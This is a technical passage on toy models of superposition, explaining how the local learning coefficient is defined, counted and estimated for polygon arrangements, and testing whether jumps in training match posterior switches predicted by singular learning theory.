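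*Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026, a different group from the one that classified the polygons) measured each feature's loss separately in models with 1,024 features. Feature i appeared with a frequency proportional to 1/i^a, so the first features were much more common than the last. Models with as many dimensions as features learned the common features first and the rare ones later. After 1,000 time units, such a model had learned only about the first 400 features. The total loss fell smoothly as a power of time. If all features matter equally for the output, the exponent is (a − 1)/a, which is only 0.09 for a = 1.1.

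When they forced the features through a bottleneck of 128 to 512 dimensions, the order disappeared and all the features improved together. Over the middle part of training, the loss fell roughly in proportion to 1/t, regardless of the features' frequencies. They do not yet know why the exponent is so close to 1.

Every feature improved gradually and at the same time as the others, but this does not contradict the suspicion of hidden jumps, because these models could not have shown jumps between polygons. Their matrix W is random and stays fixed during training, and the network learns only the output biases and a smaller matrix inside the bottleneck. The columns of W cannot move, so no feature can change its geometric role. The experiment does show that superposition and a smooth loss curve can occur together without hidden jumps.

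The total loss cannot show whether a model learns its features gradually or in thousands of separate jumps, because both can produce the same curve. In the models without a bottleneck, each feature's error shrinks exponentially from the first step, with no plateau. Suppose instead that each feature's error stayed flat and then dropped suddenly, as in the one-weight model, after a wait inversely proportional to the feature's frequency. At time t, the features still missing would be those rarer than some threshold proportional to 1/t, and their losses would add up to a power law with the same exponent as gradual learning, (a − 1)/a.

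Simulations by Zhang and colleagues offer some support for hidden stages. When the starting weights were of intermediate size, the plateaus became hard to see, but the networks still learned solutions of roughly increasing complexity. But these networks were small and had no superposition. A proper test would train W in a model with thousands of features, record every feature's dimensionality at frequent checkpoints, and measure how much of the total fall in loss happens while individual features are jumping.

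## Measuring how constrained each arrangement is: the local learning coefficient

The loss measures how well an arrangement reconstructs its features, but not how precisely the weights and biases must be set. In a hexagon, all 18 parameters must be set precisely, apart from a rotation. A pentagon has the same loss for many values of the sixth feature's column and bias. The local learning coefficient, written λ, measures how tightly the parameters are constrained. Researchers use it to measure complexity during training, and it also appears in the formula for the Bayesian posterior.

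### A definition through volume

Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, define λ by the volume of good settings around a local minimum. They take a small ball around the minimum and collect every setting in it whose loss is within ε of the minimum's. The volume V(ε) of this set shrinks as ε falls, and λ is the rate:

V(ε) ≈ constant × ε^λ

Some minima need an extra factor, a power of −log ε, but it changes much more slowly than ε^λ.

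Suppose a model has one parameter w and the loss is w². The loss is within ε of its minimum when w is between −√ε and √ε. The width of this interval is proportional to ε^½, so λ is ½. If the loss is 100w², the interval is ten times narrower, but its width is still proportional to ε^½, so λ is still ½. At an ordinary minimum with d parameters, the loss curves upward quadratically in every direction. The volume is then proportional to the product of d such widths, or ε^(d/2), so λ is d/2.

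Flat directions lower λ. If a parameter has no effect on the loss, its range doesn't shrink with ε, so it adds nothing to λ. A direction can also be partly flat, as when the loss is w⁴. The width is then proportional to ε^¼, so λ is ¼. *Math for AI safety* (2026) states that λ is at most d/2, where d is the number of parameters, and attributes most of the shortfall to directions along which the loss doesn't change. The toy model with six features has 18 parameters, so its λ is at most 9.

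λ also has a meaning in terms of information. Each time we halve an already small tolerance, we need about λ more bits to specify the set of good settings.

### Counting by hand

For the pentagon and the hexagon, λ is half the number of independent directions in which the loss curves upwards. This holds because the loss has a sum-of-squares form near these points, as Chen and colleagues found.

| Arrangement | Directions that leave the loss unchanged | Directions that raise it | λ |
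|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | rotation, sixth column (2), sixth bias | 14 | 7 |
| 5+ | rotation | 17 | 8.5 |
| 6 | rotation | 17 | 8.5 |

Halving the tolerance therefore divides the volume of good settings by 2⁷ = 128 around a pentagon and by about 362 around a hexagon.

The arrangement 5+ has the same λ as the hexagon, although it reconstructs only five features. Its sixth bias must be one twelfth, and both coordinates of its sixth column must be zero, because a nonzero column would make the live sixth output vary with the other features. These three numbers are free in the plain pentagon, so fixing them adds 1.5 to λ. The hexagon's sixth corner fixes the same three numbers at different values. λ therefore measures how much precision a solution needs, which doesn't always correspond to how many features it stores.

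For k from 5 to 8, a k-gon whose unused features all have negative biases has λ = (3k − 1)/2, regardless of the total number of features. For example, λ is 10 for a heptagon and 11.5 for an octagon.

The coefficient also depends on the data. If exactly one feature is active and it always equals 1, a hexagon with squared length 3 and biases of −2 has zero loss. The other five outputs stay at zero after any small change to the parameters, so the loss stays at zero as long as each feature outputs 1 for itself when active. These six conditions constrain six directions, which gives λ = 3, far below the hexagon's 8.5 for evenly spread data.

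### Why squares resist counting

In a square arrangement, neighbouring columns are exactly 90 degrees apart and the corner biases are exactly zero. The ReLU still removes all the interference between two neighbours if they move slightly apart, but not if they move slightly closer. The curvature therefore depends on the direction of the change, so there is no single set of upward-curving directions to count.

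For a square with four features, Chen and colleagues list four possible values of λ: 4, 4.5, 5 and 5.5. The four lengths and four biases always contribute a half each, for a total of 4. Each of the three independent angles adds another half only on the side where its interference is active.

The volume definition applies even without a single curvature, so one of the four values can be chosen with a scaling argument that is not in their paper. Very close to the square, doubling every deviation multiplies the extra loss by about four, whatever the direction. Every deviation except rotation increases the loss, because opening one angle closes another. There are 11 such directions, so the volume shrinks as ε^(11/2) and λ is 5.5.

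Chen and colleagues say the exact values for squares with six features are unknown. The same argument gives 7.5 for the plain square (arrangement 4), where only rotation and the two unused biases are free. The two unused columns are not free because the corner biases are zero, rather than negative as in a pentagon, so even a very short one causes interference at some corner. By this count the pentagon, at 7, is slightly less constrained than the square, even though it stores one more feature.

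### The estimator

Nobody can do this count for most networks, so Lau and colleagues estimate λ by sampling. They make small random changes to the trained weights and measure how much the loss rises.

1. Record the current weights w* and their loss on n data points.
2. Start a chain of small steps from w*. Each step moves the weights down the gradient of the loss, pulls them back towards w* with a restoring strength γ, and adds random noise. The step size ε (a different quantity from the tolerance above) also sets the variance of the noise.
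3. Average the loss over the chain, usually after discarding an initial stretch called the burn-in.
4. Subtract the loss at w* and multiply by n/log n.

In symbols, the estimate is

λ̂ = (n/log n) × (average loss along the chain − loss at w*)

In step 2, the sampler, stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), also multiplies the gradient by n/log n. Take a single direction with loss aw². If the chain runs long enough and the restoring pull is weak, the average of w² is 1/(2a) divided by n/log n, so the average rise in loss is ½ divided by n/log n. The estimate multiplies this rise by n/log n, which gives ½ whatever the steepness a. Seventeen such directions contribute 8.5 in total, and a flat direction contributes nothing.

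The estimator λ̂ is meant for local minima. When a training run is between plateaus or at a saddle, λ̂ can still be computed, but it no longer estimates the volume exponent.

### Opposing staircases

Chen and colleagues computed λ̂ every 30 epochs during training, with 500 sampling steps, a step size of 0.001 and a restoring strength of 1. Whenever the loss dropped from one plateau to another, the estimate rose. They call the two curves "opposing staircases". They smoothed the estimate over six measurements, which span thousands of training steps, so it can't show exactly when a jump happened.

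They also estimated λ separately at each catalogued arrangement, with settings chosen for these estimates. These values allow a comparison for all eight moves they saw in training.

| Move | Loss | Estimated λ |
|---|---|---|
| 4+--- → 4-- | 0.271 → 0.222 | 1.6 → 1.7 |
| 4++--- → 4+-- | 0.264 → 0.215 | 1.9 → 2.1 |
| 4+-- → 4- | 0.215 → 0.167 | 2.1 → 3.0 |
| 4++-- → 4+- | 0.208 → 0.160 | 2.6 → 3.4 |
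| 4+- → 4 | 0.160 → 0.111 | 3.4 → 5.3 |
| 4++- → 4+ | 0.153 → 0.104 | 4.1 → 5.8 |
| 4+ → 5 | 0.104 → 0.069 | 5.8 → 7.7 |
| 5 → 5+ | 0.069 → 0.062 | 7.7 → 9.9 |

The estimate rises in every row, but the first two rises are weaker evidence because they are only 0.1 and 0.2, while the standard deviations of those estimates are between 0.8 and 1.0. The rise in the last row is reliable because the exact values are 7 and 8.5.

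The move from 4+ to 5 is more doubtful. If the scaling argument is right, the plain square has an exact λ of 7.5, and the fixed positive bias of 4+ would normally add another half. The exact coefficient would then fall in this move while the estimate rises. One possible reason is that λ describes the limit of very small changes, whereas the chain explores larger ones. From a square, it can reach points where an unused bias is above zero and the loss is lower, which lowers the average loss.

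### How the estimate goes wrong

The estimate fails most visibly when it is negative. This occurs whenever the average loss along the chain is below the starting loss, which happens if the chain slides into a lower-loss arrangement. With 1,000 data points, n/log n is about 145, so a slide from 4++--- to 4+--, which lowers the loss by 0.049, reduces the estimate by about 7. Chen and colleagues saw negative values at the flattest, highest-loss squares. They still used one setting for all their training curves because they couldn't know in advance which arrangements a run would visit.

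Even a chain that does not move to another arrangement can sample too large a region. At a hexagon with λ = 8.5 and 1,000 data points, the average rise in loss should be about 0.059, almost three times the gap in loss between the hexagon and the pentagon, so the chain samples a region much larger than the bottom of the hexagon's bowl. Flat directions cause a similar problem at the pentagon. Over 500 steps of size 0.001, a free parameter typically drifts by about 0.6, but the sixth column starts to interfere with the corners when its length reaches 0.24 to 0.30.

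For the separate estimates, Chen and colleagues used 5,000 data points, a restoring strength of 0.1 and ten chains of 10,000 steps. They discarded any chain in which more than 5 per cent of the samples had a lower loss than the starting point, and chose the step size by hand so that most chains passed.

| Arrangement | Exact λ | Estimate | Standard deviation across chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | 7.7 | 0.85 |
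| 5+ | 8.5 | 9.9 | 1.27 |
| 6 | 8.5 | 9.0 | 0.59 |

All three estimates are too high, and the last two exceed 9, the largest value possible with 18 parameters. The estimate for 5+ is 0.9 higher than the one for the hexagon, although their exact values are equal. The estimated difference between the pentagon and the hexagon is more accurate, at 1.3 instead of 1.5.

The hand-picked step sizes make it harder to compare distant rows of the catalogue. They range from 0.0000005 for the flattest squares to 0.00005 for the pentagons and the hexagon. Every chain runs for the same number of steps, so in a flat direction it drifts about 0.07 with the smallest step size and 0.7 with the largest. The loss rises little when a chain barely moves, so the small steps may partly explain the low estimates for the high-loss squares. These squares should have lower coefficients anyway, because a switched-off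 corner frees several parameters, but how much lower is uncertain.

Neubauer and Assis chose their sampling settings by a grid search and warn readers to ignore the absolute values of the estimates. They advise comparing estimates only within one sparsity, because changing the sparsity changes the loss function. The exact value of 8.5 also can't serve as a reference for their hexagons, which were trained on features that are either 0 or 1. Within a sparsity, they generally found higher estimates at lower losses. At a sparsity of 0.811, for example, among the runs that started from a noisy square, the run with the highest loss had the lowest estimate, and the run with the lowest loss had the highest estimate. Both ended as squares, so the estimate can distinguish between solutions with the same number of corners.

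### What later tests changed

Lau and colleagues tested their estimator on deep linear networks, which have several layers but no ReLU. Mathematicians have derived exact coefficients for these networks, and the estimates were close to the theoretical values for networks of up to 100 million parameters. However, each theoretical value was the smallest coefficient among all optimal parameter settings, which is only a lower bound for the setting they sampled.

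Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, removed this weakness by constructing settings whose own coefficients they could calculate, then compared five samplers. Plain SGLD, the kind of sampler Chen and colleagues used, could give the right average only in a narrow range of step sizes, where many of its chains diverged. A version that rescales its steps as RMSProp does was accurate over a wider range and ranked settings by complexity more reliably.

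When the step size is too large, the rescaled sampler returns absurdly large values or no number at all, while plain SGLD can return a plausible wrong number. Plain SGLD also underestimated λ at the flattest minima but was accurate at less flat ones. If the same happens in the toy model, it would exaggerate the difference between flat squares and pentagons. No theorem yet guarantees that these samplers converge in such landscapes. The existing proofs assume a limit on how fast the gradient can grow, and deep linear networks with more than one layer violate that assumption.

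Some later work uses the rescaled sampler, including *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026). Exact calculation works for special cases such as deep linear networks, but Hitchcock and Hoogland describe it as intractable in general. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) presents an algorithm that always finishes, but it handles polynomials in two parameters rather than 18.

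Settings from other papers are a poor guide. The step sizes in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) differ by a factor of 300 between experiments. Researchers also replace n/log n with other multipliers because the sampler then behaves better, as *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (2025) explains. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) uses a multiplier of 30 for small transformers, which would be far too low for the toy model. The chain around a hexagon would then give the right answer only if its average loss were about 0.33, the loss of a network that outputs zero for every input.

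How that paper chose its settings is more useful than the settings. It swept over step sizes and multipliers, looked for the bend where the estimates change behaviour, and plotted the loss along the chains to decide how many early steps to discard. It kept the last 1,500 of 4,000 steps in each of eight chains.

### Checking an estimate against 7 and 8.5

We have three correct values of λ for the toy model, so it makes sense to test the sampler against them before applying it to a training run. Most people who estimate λ have no correct value to compare with.

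1. Set the weights and biases to the exact pentagon, 5+ and hexagon, and run the sampler from each with the same settings.
2. Use a large n. The data are synthetic, so this costs little. With 100,000 data points, the average rise in loss around a hexagon should be only 0.001, well below the spacing between the known loss levels. The step size has to shrink as n grows, and the chains need more steps to compensate.
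3. Vary the step size and look for a range in which the estimates stay near 7, 8.5 and 8.5. An estimate above 9 is wrong whatever the arrangement.
4. Plot the loss along every chain. A lasting fall to a lower level means that the chain has left the arrangement.

The pentagon and the hexagon differ by 1.5, so the estimate can distinguish them only if its errors are well below that. Comparing 5+ with the hexagon is a stricter test, because any consistent difference between them comes from the sampler.

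Settings that pass at these three points may still fail at the flatter squares. One check is to run them on the square with all four corners switched off and no positive biases. Its output is zero for every input and stays zero after any small change, so its λ is exactly 0. A clearly negative estimate means that the chain has moved to a lower loss and that the step size or number of steps is too large for arrangements this flat.

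## Predicting when the Bayesian posterior switches polygon

The hexagon has a lower loss than the pentagon, but the pentagon has a lower λ. Singular learning theory combines loss and λ into a single quantity, so we can estimate the sample size at which the posterior switches from the pentagon to the hexagon. Chen and colleagues checked this estimate by sampling.

### How each data point changes the posterior

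To get from the prior to the posterior, a Bayesian learner multiplies the weight of every setting by the probability of each data point under that setting, then rescales the weights to add up to 1.

Computing the posterior requires a probability for each input, which the toy model doesn't supply. Chen and colleagues assume that an input differs from the network's output by bell-curve noise, so its probability falls exponentially with the squared error. If a parameter setting has average loss Lₙ on n data points, updating on the data multiplies its prior weight by e^(−nLₙ).

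Suppose the prior gives region A 1,000 times as much weight as region B, but every setting in B has a loss lower by 0.02. Each data point then multiplies B's weight relative to A's by e^0.02, or about 1.02, and this advantage compounds. After 100 data points, A still has 135 times as much weight as B. After 345, the weights are about equal, and after 1,000, B has about 485,000 times as much weight as A.

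### The local free energy

In that example, the sizes of the two regions stayed fixed. In a real network, the settings within a region differ in loss, and fewer of them keep significant weight as data accumulate. After n data points, a setting whose loss is 1/n above the region's minimum has had its weight reduced by a factor of e relative to the best setting. So, roughly, only settings with loss within 1/n of the minimum still contribute much. By the volume definition of λ, the volume of those settings is proportional to (1/n)^λ.

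The total weight of a region is therefore about e^(−nL) × n^(−λ) × a constant, where L is the lowest loss in the region. The local free energy is minus the logarithm of that weight:

F ≈ nL + λ log n + c

The logarithm is natural, so lowering the free energy by one unit multiplies the posterior weight by about 2.7.

Watanabe proved the precise version for large n, which has an additional term, −(m − 1) log log n, where m is a whole number called the multiplicity. This term matters only at minima where the volume has an extra power of −log ε. Watanabe's formula also uses the loss on the actual data, Lₙ, which Chen and colleagues replace with the exact average loss L. They put everything smaller than log n into c.

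Statisticians have long compared separate models by their fit and complexity in this way. Chen and colleagues follow Watanabe in applying the comparison to regions within one model, and call it internal model selection. Doubling the number of data points doubles the loss term but adds only 0.69 times λ to the complexity term. With little data, the complexity term can outweigh the loss term, so the posterior can favour simple arrangements even if they are inaccurate. With enough data, the posterior always favours the arrangement with the lower loss.

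To find the critical sample size for two arrangements, set their free energies equal:

n ΔL + Δλ log n + Δc = 0

Each Δ is the value for the second arrangement minus the value for the first. If the constants are equal, this becomes n/log n = −Δλ/ΔL. So when the second arrangement has slightly lower loss but a much larger λ, the posterior switches to it only with a lot of data.

### From the pentagon to the hexagon

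For six features, the loss difference is 0.04819 − 0.06874 = −0.02055, and the λ difference is 8.5 − 7 = 1.5. Nobody knows the remaining constant exactly, but Chen and colleagues assume that most of it comes from the prior. Their prior is a standard normal distribution for every weight and bias, so its density at a point is proportional to e^(−c), where c is half the sum of the squared parameters.

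- For the pentagon, five columns of squared length 1.370 and five biases of −0.282 give 3.624.
- For the hexagon, six columns of squared length 1.744 and six biases of −0.618 give 6.378.

The difference is 2.7535. The hexagon's longer columns and stronger biases make it less probable before any data arrive. Solving the equation gives n = 601, where the loss term is −12.35 and the other two terms are 9.60 and 2.75.

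The table shows the free energies up to that point. The last column gives the hexagon's share of the combined weight of the three arrangements.

| n | 5 | 5+ | 6 | Share of the hexagon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 42.7 | 49.0 | 50.3 | 0.05% |
| 300 | 64.2 | 70.7 | 69.3 | 0.6% |
| 500 | 81.5 | 87.4 | 83.3 | 14% |
| 601 | 89.7 | 95.2 | 89.7 | 50% |
| 700 | 97.6 | 102.6 | 95.8 | 86% |
| 1,000 | 120.7 | 124.1 | 113.3 | 99.9% |

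The switch is abrupt compared with the whole range of n, but both polygons hold a substantial share of the posterior between 500 and 700 data points.

The arrangement 5+ never has the highest posterior probability. Its loss is lower than the pentagon's, but its λ is as high as the hexagon's, so by the formula it becomes more probable than the pentagon only at about n = 1,594. By then the hexagon is far more probable than both.

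### How much the prediction depends on its inputs

Near n = 601, adding one unit to either polygon's free energy moves the switch by about 55 data points. The prior and modest errors in λ therefore matter a good deal.

| Version of the calculation | Critical sample size |
|---|---|
| As published | 601 |
| No constant | 445 |
| Normal prior with standard deviation 2 | 485 |
| Normal prior with standard deviation 0.5 | 1,043 |
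| Sampled estimates of λ instead of exact values | 539 |
| Factor of ½ included in the loss | 1,317 |

A wide prior gives short and long columns nearly the same density, so the predicted switch point approaches 445. A narrow prior penalizes the hexagon heavily and delays the switch.

The last row comes from an inconsistency in notation. Chen and colleagues include a factor of ½ in front of the squared error in their probability density but omit it from their loss.

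For switches between other arrangements, λ is uncertain. Chen and colleagues also calculate the critical sample size for the switch from 4+ to 5. Using a λ difference of 2, they get about 380, or 327 without the constant. But their sampled estimate for 4+ is 5.76, which makes the difference 1.24 and the critical sample size about 237. If the exact λ of 4+ is 8, as the scaling argument for squares suggests, the difference is −1 and the pentagon has the higher posterior after about five data points. The pentagon-to-hexagon switch is the better test because both of its coefficients are known exactly.

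### Sampling the posterior

A formula that holds for very large n may fail at n = 600, so Chen and colleagues drew samples from the posterior and counted the polygons. They used Markov chain Monte Carlo, in which a chain moves randomly through the parameter space. The rules for its moves ensure that, over a long enough run, the time it spends in each region is proportional to that region's posterior probability.

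Their method, the No-U-Turn sampler, uses the gradient to take long steps. It treats the current setting as a ball on a frictionless surface whose height is minus the log of the posterior. It gives the ball a random push, follows it until the path begins to turn back on itself, and picks a new setting from the path. This explores the posterior much faster than taking small random steps.

For each sample size, the procedure was as follows.

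1. Draw n inputs in the one-active-feature limit.
2. Start six chains at random settings, discard the first 500 iterations of each, and run 5,000 more.
3. Keep every tenth setting, which gives 3,000 samples.
4. Class each sample by the number of corners, counted with the rubber-band method, and the number of positive biases. Five corners and no positive biases count as 5, for example.
5. Repeat with ten random seeds, each with a new dataset, and average the proportions.

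The pentagon and hexagon curves crossed between n = 600 and n = 700. Most of the posterior was on the pentagon below that range and on the hexagon above it.

Counting corners could mislabel samples that don't resemble any known polygon. To check for this, Chen and colleagues plotted the samples with t-SNE, which maps high-dimensional points to two dimensions and places similar ones close together. They defined similarity so that rotation and column order didn't matter but the sign of each bias did. They then inspected samples from each cluster. At n = 1,000, the largest cluster consisted of hexagons with biases near the optimal value. A smaller one held pentagons, some with a short sixth column and a strongly negative sixth bias, and there were a few samples of 5+. Similar inspections at 500 and 700 confirmed that the leading polygon changes between those sizes.

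This is good evidence that the switch happens, and in the direction the theory predicts. The sampler's instructions don't include polygons or λ.

### How close the agreement really is

The match between 601 and the observed range is less impressive than it looks. The written description of the sampler refers to the density with the factor of ½. If the code followed that description, the right number to compare with the experiment is 1,317, and the formula is off by a factor of two.

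The constant term is a bigger problem. Chen and colleagues say that constant and lower-order terms are poorly understood, and *Programs as Singularities* (2025), which applies the free energy to program synthesis, raises the same concern. Terms of order n, log n, log log n and 1 can all compete, so λ is only a starting point for the theory.

We can estimate part of what is missing for these two polygons. The term λ log n treats the range of good values along every constrained direction as 1/√n wide, however steeply the loss rises. For the bias of one corner of the hexagon, the second derivative of H is 6.15, so the second derivative of the loss is 6.15/18 = 0.34. The effective width is then √(2π/(0.34n)), or 4.3/√n, which is more than four times what the formula assumes. Correcting this one direction lowers the hexagon's free energy by 1.5 and moves the predicted switch from 601 to about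 520.

The pentagon has wide directions too, but the hexagon has three more constrained directions for the correction to act on. Multiplying the widths for all of them, in both polygons, favours the hexagon by about six units, which is more than twice the size of the prior term and has the opposite sign. This would put the switch between 200 and 250 data points, or twice that with the factor of ½. The calculation is new, and it treats each bowl as exactly quadratic, which is a crude approximation at such small sample sizes. But it means that a constant based only on the prior can't be trusted to place the switch within a hundred data points.

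Random variation in the data has the opposite effect. A pentagon incurs a squared error each time the feature it leaves out occurs. With 600 data points, these errors sum to 33 on average, with a standard deviation of about 4. At 55 data points per unit, a typical fluctuation could move the switch by more than 200 data points. The fluctuations don't simply cancel, because a pentagon can leave out any of six features, and the posterior favours the pentagons whose missing feature adds the least error in the dataset at hand. This should keep the pentagon ahead for longer than the average loss suggests. The experiment includes this effect, averaged over ten datasets, but the theoretical curve does not.

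The samples at n = 1,000 also suggest that the real switch is more gradual than the formula implies. The formula predicts about two pentagons and no 5+ in 3,000 samples, but the inspected run had a visible cluster of pentagons and a few samples of 5+. This too may be chance, since the run used a single dataset.

Every version of the calculation still predicts a switch from the pentagon to the hexagon. The experiment supports this order much better than it supports the number 601.

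### Four and five features

Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with fewer features, where the theory predicts something different.

With four features, the square reconstructs everything perfectly and any triangle leaves an error, so the theory predicts no switch. The square did dominate the posterior samples at every sample size tried. Here the samples were classed only by their number of corners, because a perfect square has biases of exactly zero, and the slightest noise makes some of them positive.

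With five features, the comparison is between a square, which leaves one feature out and has a loss of 0.0667, and a pentagon, which stores all five and has a loss of 0.0158. The theory predicts a switch from the square to the pentagon, and the samples showed one. The theory predicts only roughly where the switch happens, because the four candidate values of λ for the square give critical sample sizes from about 190 to about 380.

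The square whose unused feature has a positive bias, 4+, never dominated the posterior at any n, even though its loss of 0.0567 is clearly lower than the plain square's. This follows from the formula. With the coefficients that Chen and colleagues list, the positive bias adds 1 to λ and lowers the loss by only 0.01, so 4+ doesn't overtake the plain square until about n = 650. By then the pentagon has more than 100,000 times the weight of either. An arrangement with an intermediate loss dominates the posterior only if its λ is low enough for it to overtake the simpler arrangement before one with a lower loss overtakes both.

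Chen and colleagues adjusted the classification again to keep plain squares with a little noise in their corner biases from being counted as 4+. A sample with four corners counted as 4+ only if every column with a positive bias was shorter than 0.5.

### Where the sampling stops working

Below about n = 400, the proportions are hard to interpret. The posterior is so spread out that many samples lie far from any critical point, sometimes near the border between two classes, so a sample's label is a poor guide to its arrangement. Squares with switched-off corners, which the classification doesn't separate, also begin to make up a noticeable share of the posterior. Chen and colleagues warn against reading much into the match between theory and experiment in this range. The formula is also least reliable there, because it leaves out terms that matter most when n is small.

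The formula should become more accurate at large n, but the chains get stuck. Each polygon's share of the samples is meaningful only if the chains move between polygons often enough, so Chen and colleagues plotted the loss and the polygon label along every chain. A chain that moves often enough visits every arrangement that any other chain visits. The chains met this standard in all the experiments behind the published proportions. At n = 1,000, for instance, every chain spent most of its time at the hexagon but also visited other polygons.

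The check failed at n = 4,000. Most of the six chains were at 5+ when recording began and rarely left it, and only one of these reached the hexagon. Another chain was already at the hexagon when recording began and produced most of the hexagon samples. One chain stayed in a very narrow band of loss for many iterations. The measured share of hexagons depended mainly on how many chains happened to start at the hexagon.

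At that size, the true posterior clearly favors the hexagon. 5+ and the hexagon have the same λ, so their weights differ only through the loss and the constant, and the formula gives the hexagon about 10²² times as much weight. Correcting the constant by several units would still leave the hexagon overwhelmingly favored. The chains nevertheless produced mostly 5+.

This happens because a chain that leaves 5+ has to pass through parameter settings with a higher loss, and the posterior weight of those settings falls exponentially with n. Chains cross easily at a few hundred data points, but at 4,000 a crossing is so improbable that 5,000 iterations are usually too few.

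At large n, the sampler's output depends on its random initial setting, much as the result of a training run depends on its seed, even though the posterior itself has no starting point. Running more chains would not correct the proportions, because they would still depend on how many chains started near each polygon. The six-feature experiment can therefore test the formula only from about 400 data points up to somewhere below 4,000, a range that happens to include the pentagon-to-hexagon switch.

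## Testing whether jumps in training match jumps in the posterior

Three of the training runs described earlier went from the square 4+ to a pentagon. According to the free-energy formula, the posterior makes the same switch somewhere in the first few hundred data points. Chen and colleagues conjecture that whenever a training run jumps between two arrangements, the posterior switches between the same two at some sample size. They call this the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis.

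### Two kinds of jump

| | Training transition | Posterior transition |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | the number of training steps | the number of data points, n |
| What moves | one setting of the parameters | the probability held by whole regions |
| What decides the move | the slope of the loss along the run's path, plus noise | the loss, λ and prior weight of the two regions |
| Can a barrier prevent it? | yes | no |

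Jumps in training can't match jumps in the posterior in timing. The formula predicts that the posterior switches to the hexagon at n = 601. The runs drew batches of 20 from a fixed set of 1,000 examples. If every example drawn counted as a new data point, a run would pass n = 601 after about 30 of its 225,000 steps. If only distinct examples count, n soon reaches 1,000 and stays there. According to the formula, the posterior then strongly favours the hexagon, but the runs settled at squares and pentagons. The hypothesis is therefore only about whether a matching posterior transition exists.

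Jumps in training and jumps in the posterior involve the same polygons because both depend on where the gradient of the loss is zero. Each training step is proportional to the gradient, so a run slows down near any critical point. The posterior density is proportional to e^(−nL) times the prior. With a standard normal prior, the gradient of the loss at a peak of the posterior is −w/n, where w is the parameter setting. For n = 600 and a weight of about 1, the gradient with respect to that weight is less than 0.002 in size, so the peaks lie very close to critical points.

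The overlap is incomplete. Training slows down at saddles too, but the posterior peaks only near local minima.

### Deriving the test

If the constants are equal, the critical sample size from the previous section is the n that solves the following equation, with each Δ again the later value minus the earlier one:

n/log n = −Δλ/ΔL

A training transition lowers the loss, so ΔL is negative. The left side is positive for every n above 1, so a solution exists only if Δλ is positive. If λ falls together with the loss, the later arrangement has higher posterior probability at every sample size, so the posterior has no transition. λ must also rise by at least 2.72 times the drop in loss, because n/log n is never less than 2.72. For a typical drop of 0.05, λ must rise by at least 0.13.

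Chen and colleagues derive a second condition for runs that jump twice. If the posterior makes the same two switches in the same order, the second switch has the larger critical sample size. Since n/log n increases with n (for n above 2.72), the second switch also has the larger value of −Δλ/ΔL. The second jump must therefore lower the loss by less per unit increase in λ than the first. On a plot of loss against λ, the line joining the run's successive arrangements must get flatter.

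The constants can change both conditions. There is usually a crossing if λ and the constant both rise, and there can be none if both fall. If they change in opposite directions, we have to calculate and compare the free energies.

### The eight observed jumps

The table shows the test results for every jump seen in training, using exact values of λ for 5 and 5+ and sampled estimates for the squares. The critical sample sizes follow from the losses, coefficients and prior terms that Chen and colleagues list, though they judged most crossings from plots.

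| Move | Rise in λ | Loss saved per unit of λ | Critical n without constants | Critical n with constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4++--- → 4+-- | 0.20 | 0.247 | 9 | 23 |
| 4+-- → 4- | 0.90 | 0.054 | 81 | 94 |
| 4+--- → 4-- | 0.07 | 0.694 | none | 14 |
| 4++-- → 4+- | 0.80 | 0.061 | 69 | 82 |
| 4+- → 4 | 1.90 | 0.026 | 209 | 222 |
| 4++- → 4+ | 1.66 | 0.0292 | 177 | 190 |
| 4+ → 5 | 1.24 | 0.0286 | 182 | 237 |
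| 5 → 5+ | 1.50 | 0.0046 | 1,594 | 1,594 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that six of the eight jumps probably have an underlying posterior transition. They find the evidence inconclusive for 4++--- → 4+-- and 4+--- → 4--, because those switches would happen at very small n, where small errors in λ or the constants determine the answer. Both estimated rises in λ are well within the error. It's also doubtful that the formula describes the posterior at all at a sample size of 14 or 23.

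The verdict on 4+ → 5 is less certain than the paper suggests. As the previous section showed, the switch comes at about 380 data points with the paper's λ difference of 2 (327 without the constants), and at 237 with the sampled estimate. The jump passes the test either way. But if the exact λ of 4+ is 8, as the scaling argument for squares suggests, λ falls by 1 during the jump. There would then be no posterior transition without the constants, and with them it would come between four and five data points, which means very little. Three of the seven runs in the appendix made this jump, so the hypothesis could fail for the most common polygon change in the experiment.

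The flattening condition holds for all four pairs of successive jumps, but for one pair the margin is only 2 per cent. Loss falls by 0.0292 per unit increase in λ in the jump 4++- → 4+, and by 0.0286 in the next jump, 4+ → 5. Raising the λ estimate for 4+ by 0.02 would make the second figure larger than the first, and that estimate has a standard deviation of 1.53.

### How hard the test is to pass

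Many theories of learning predict that the loss falls while complexity rises. Chen and colleagues point out in their review that researchers had already shown this for deep linear networks, where training adds one component at a time, and for some non-linear models whose output depends on only a few directions of the input. Those results can be explained without a posterior, so a rise in λ at each jump is consistent with the Bayesian hypothesis but doesn't favour it over these other explanations.

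This part of the test is weak in the toy model. In 151 of the 153 pairs formed by the 18 catalogued arrangements, the arrangement with the lower loss has the higher estimated λ. A process that chose moves to lower loss at random from the catalogue would therefore pass on almost every move, and would have about a 90 per cent chance of passing on eight in a row.

The two exceptions are 4++--- → 4-- and 5+ → 6. Neither is among the eight observed jumps, so training could in principle have violated the prediction but did not. A jump from 5+ to the hexagon would hardly have refuted the hypothesis, though, because the two arrangements have the same exact λ. Without the constants there is no switch between them, but the prior terms create one at about n = 202.

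The flattening condition is more demanding. If the order of each pair were a coin toss, all four would pass only one time in sixteen. Passing all four is therefore modest support, and the four include the pair that passes by 2 per cent and another in which the estimated rise at the first jump is well within the error.

### Switches that training does not make

The clearest posterior transition in the toy model, from the pentagon to the hexagon, has never appeared in training. Chen and colleagues consider this consistent with the hypothesis, which is that a training transition implies a posterior transition, not the reverse. They expect some posterior transitions to have no counterpart in training because the two regions are far apart or have a high barrier between them. In this case, the sixth feature's output is dead, so its bias receives no gradient.

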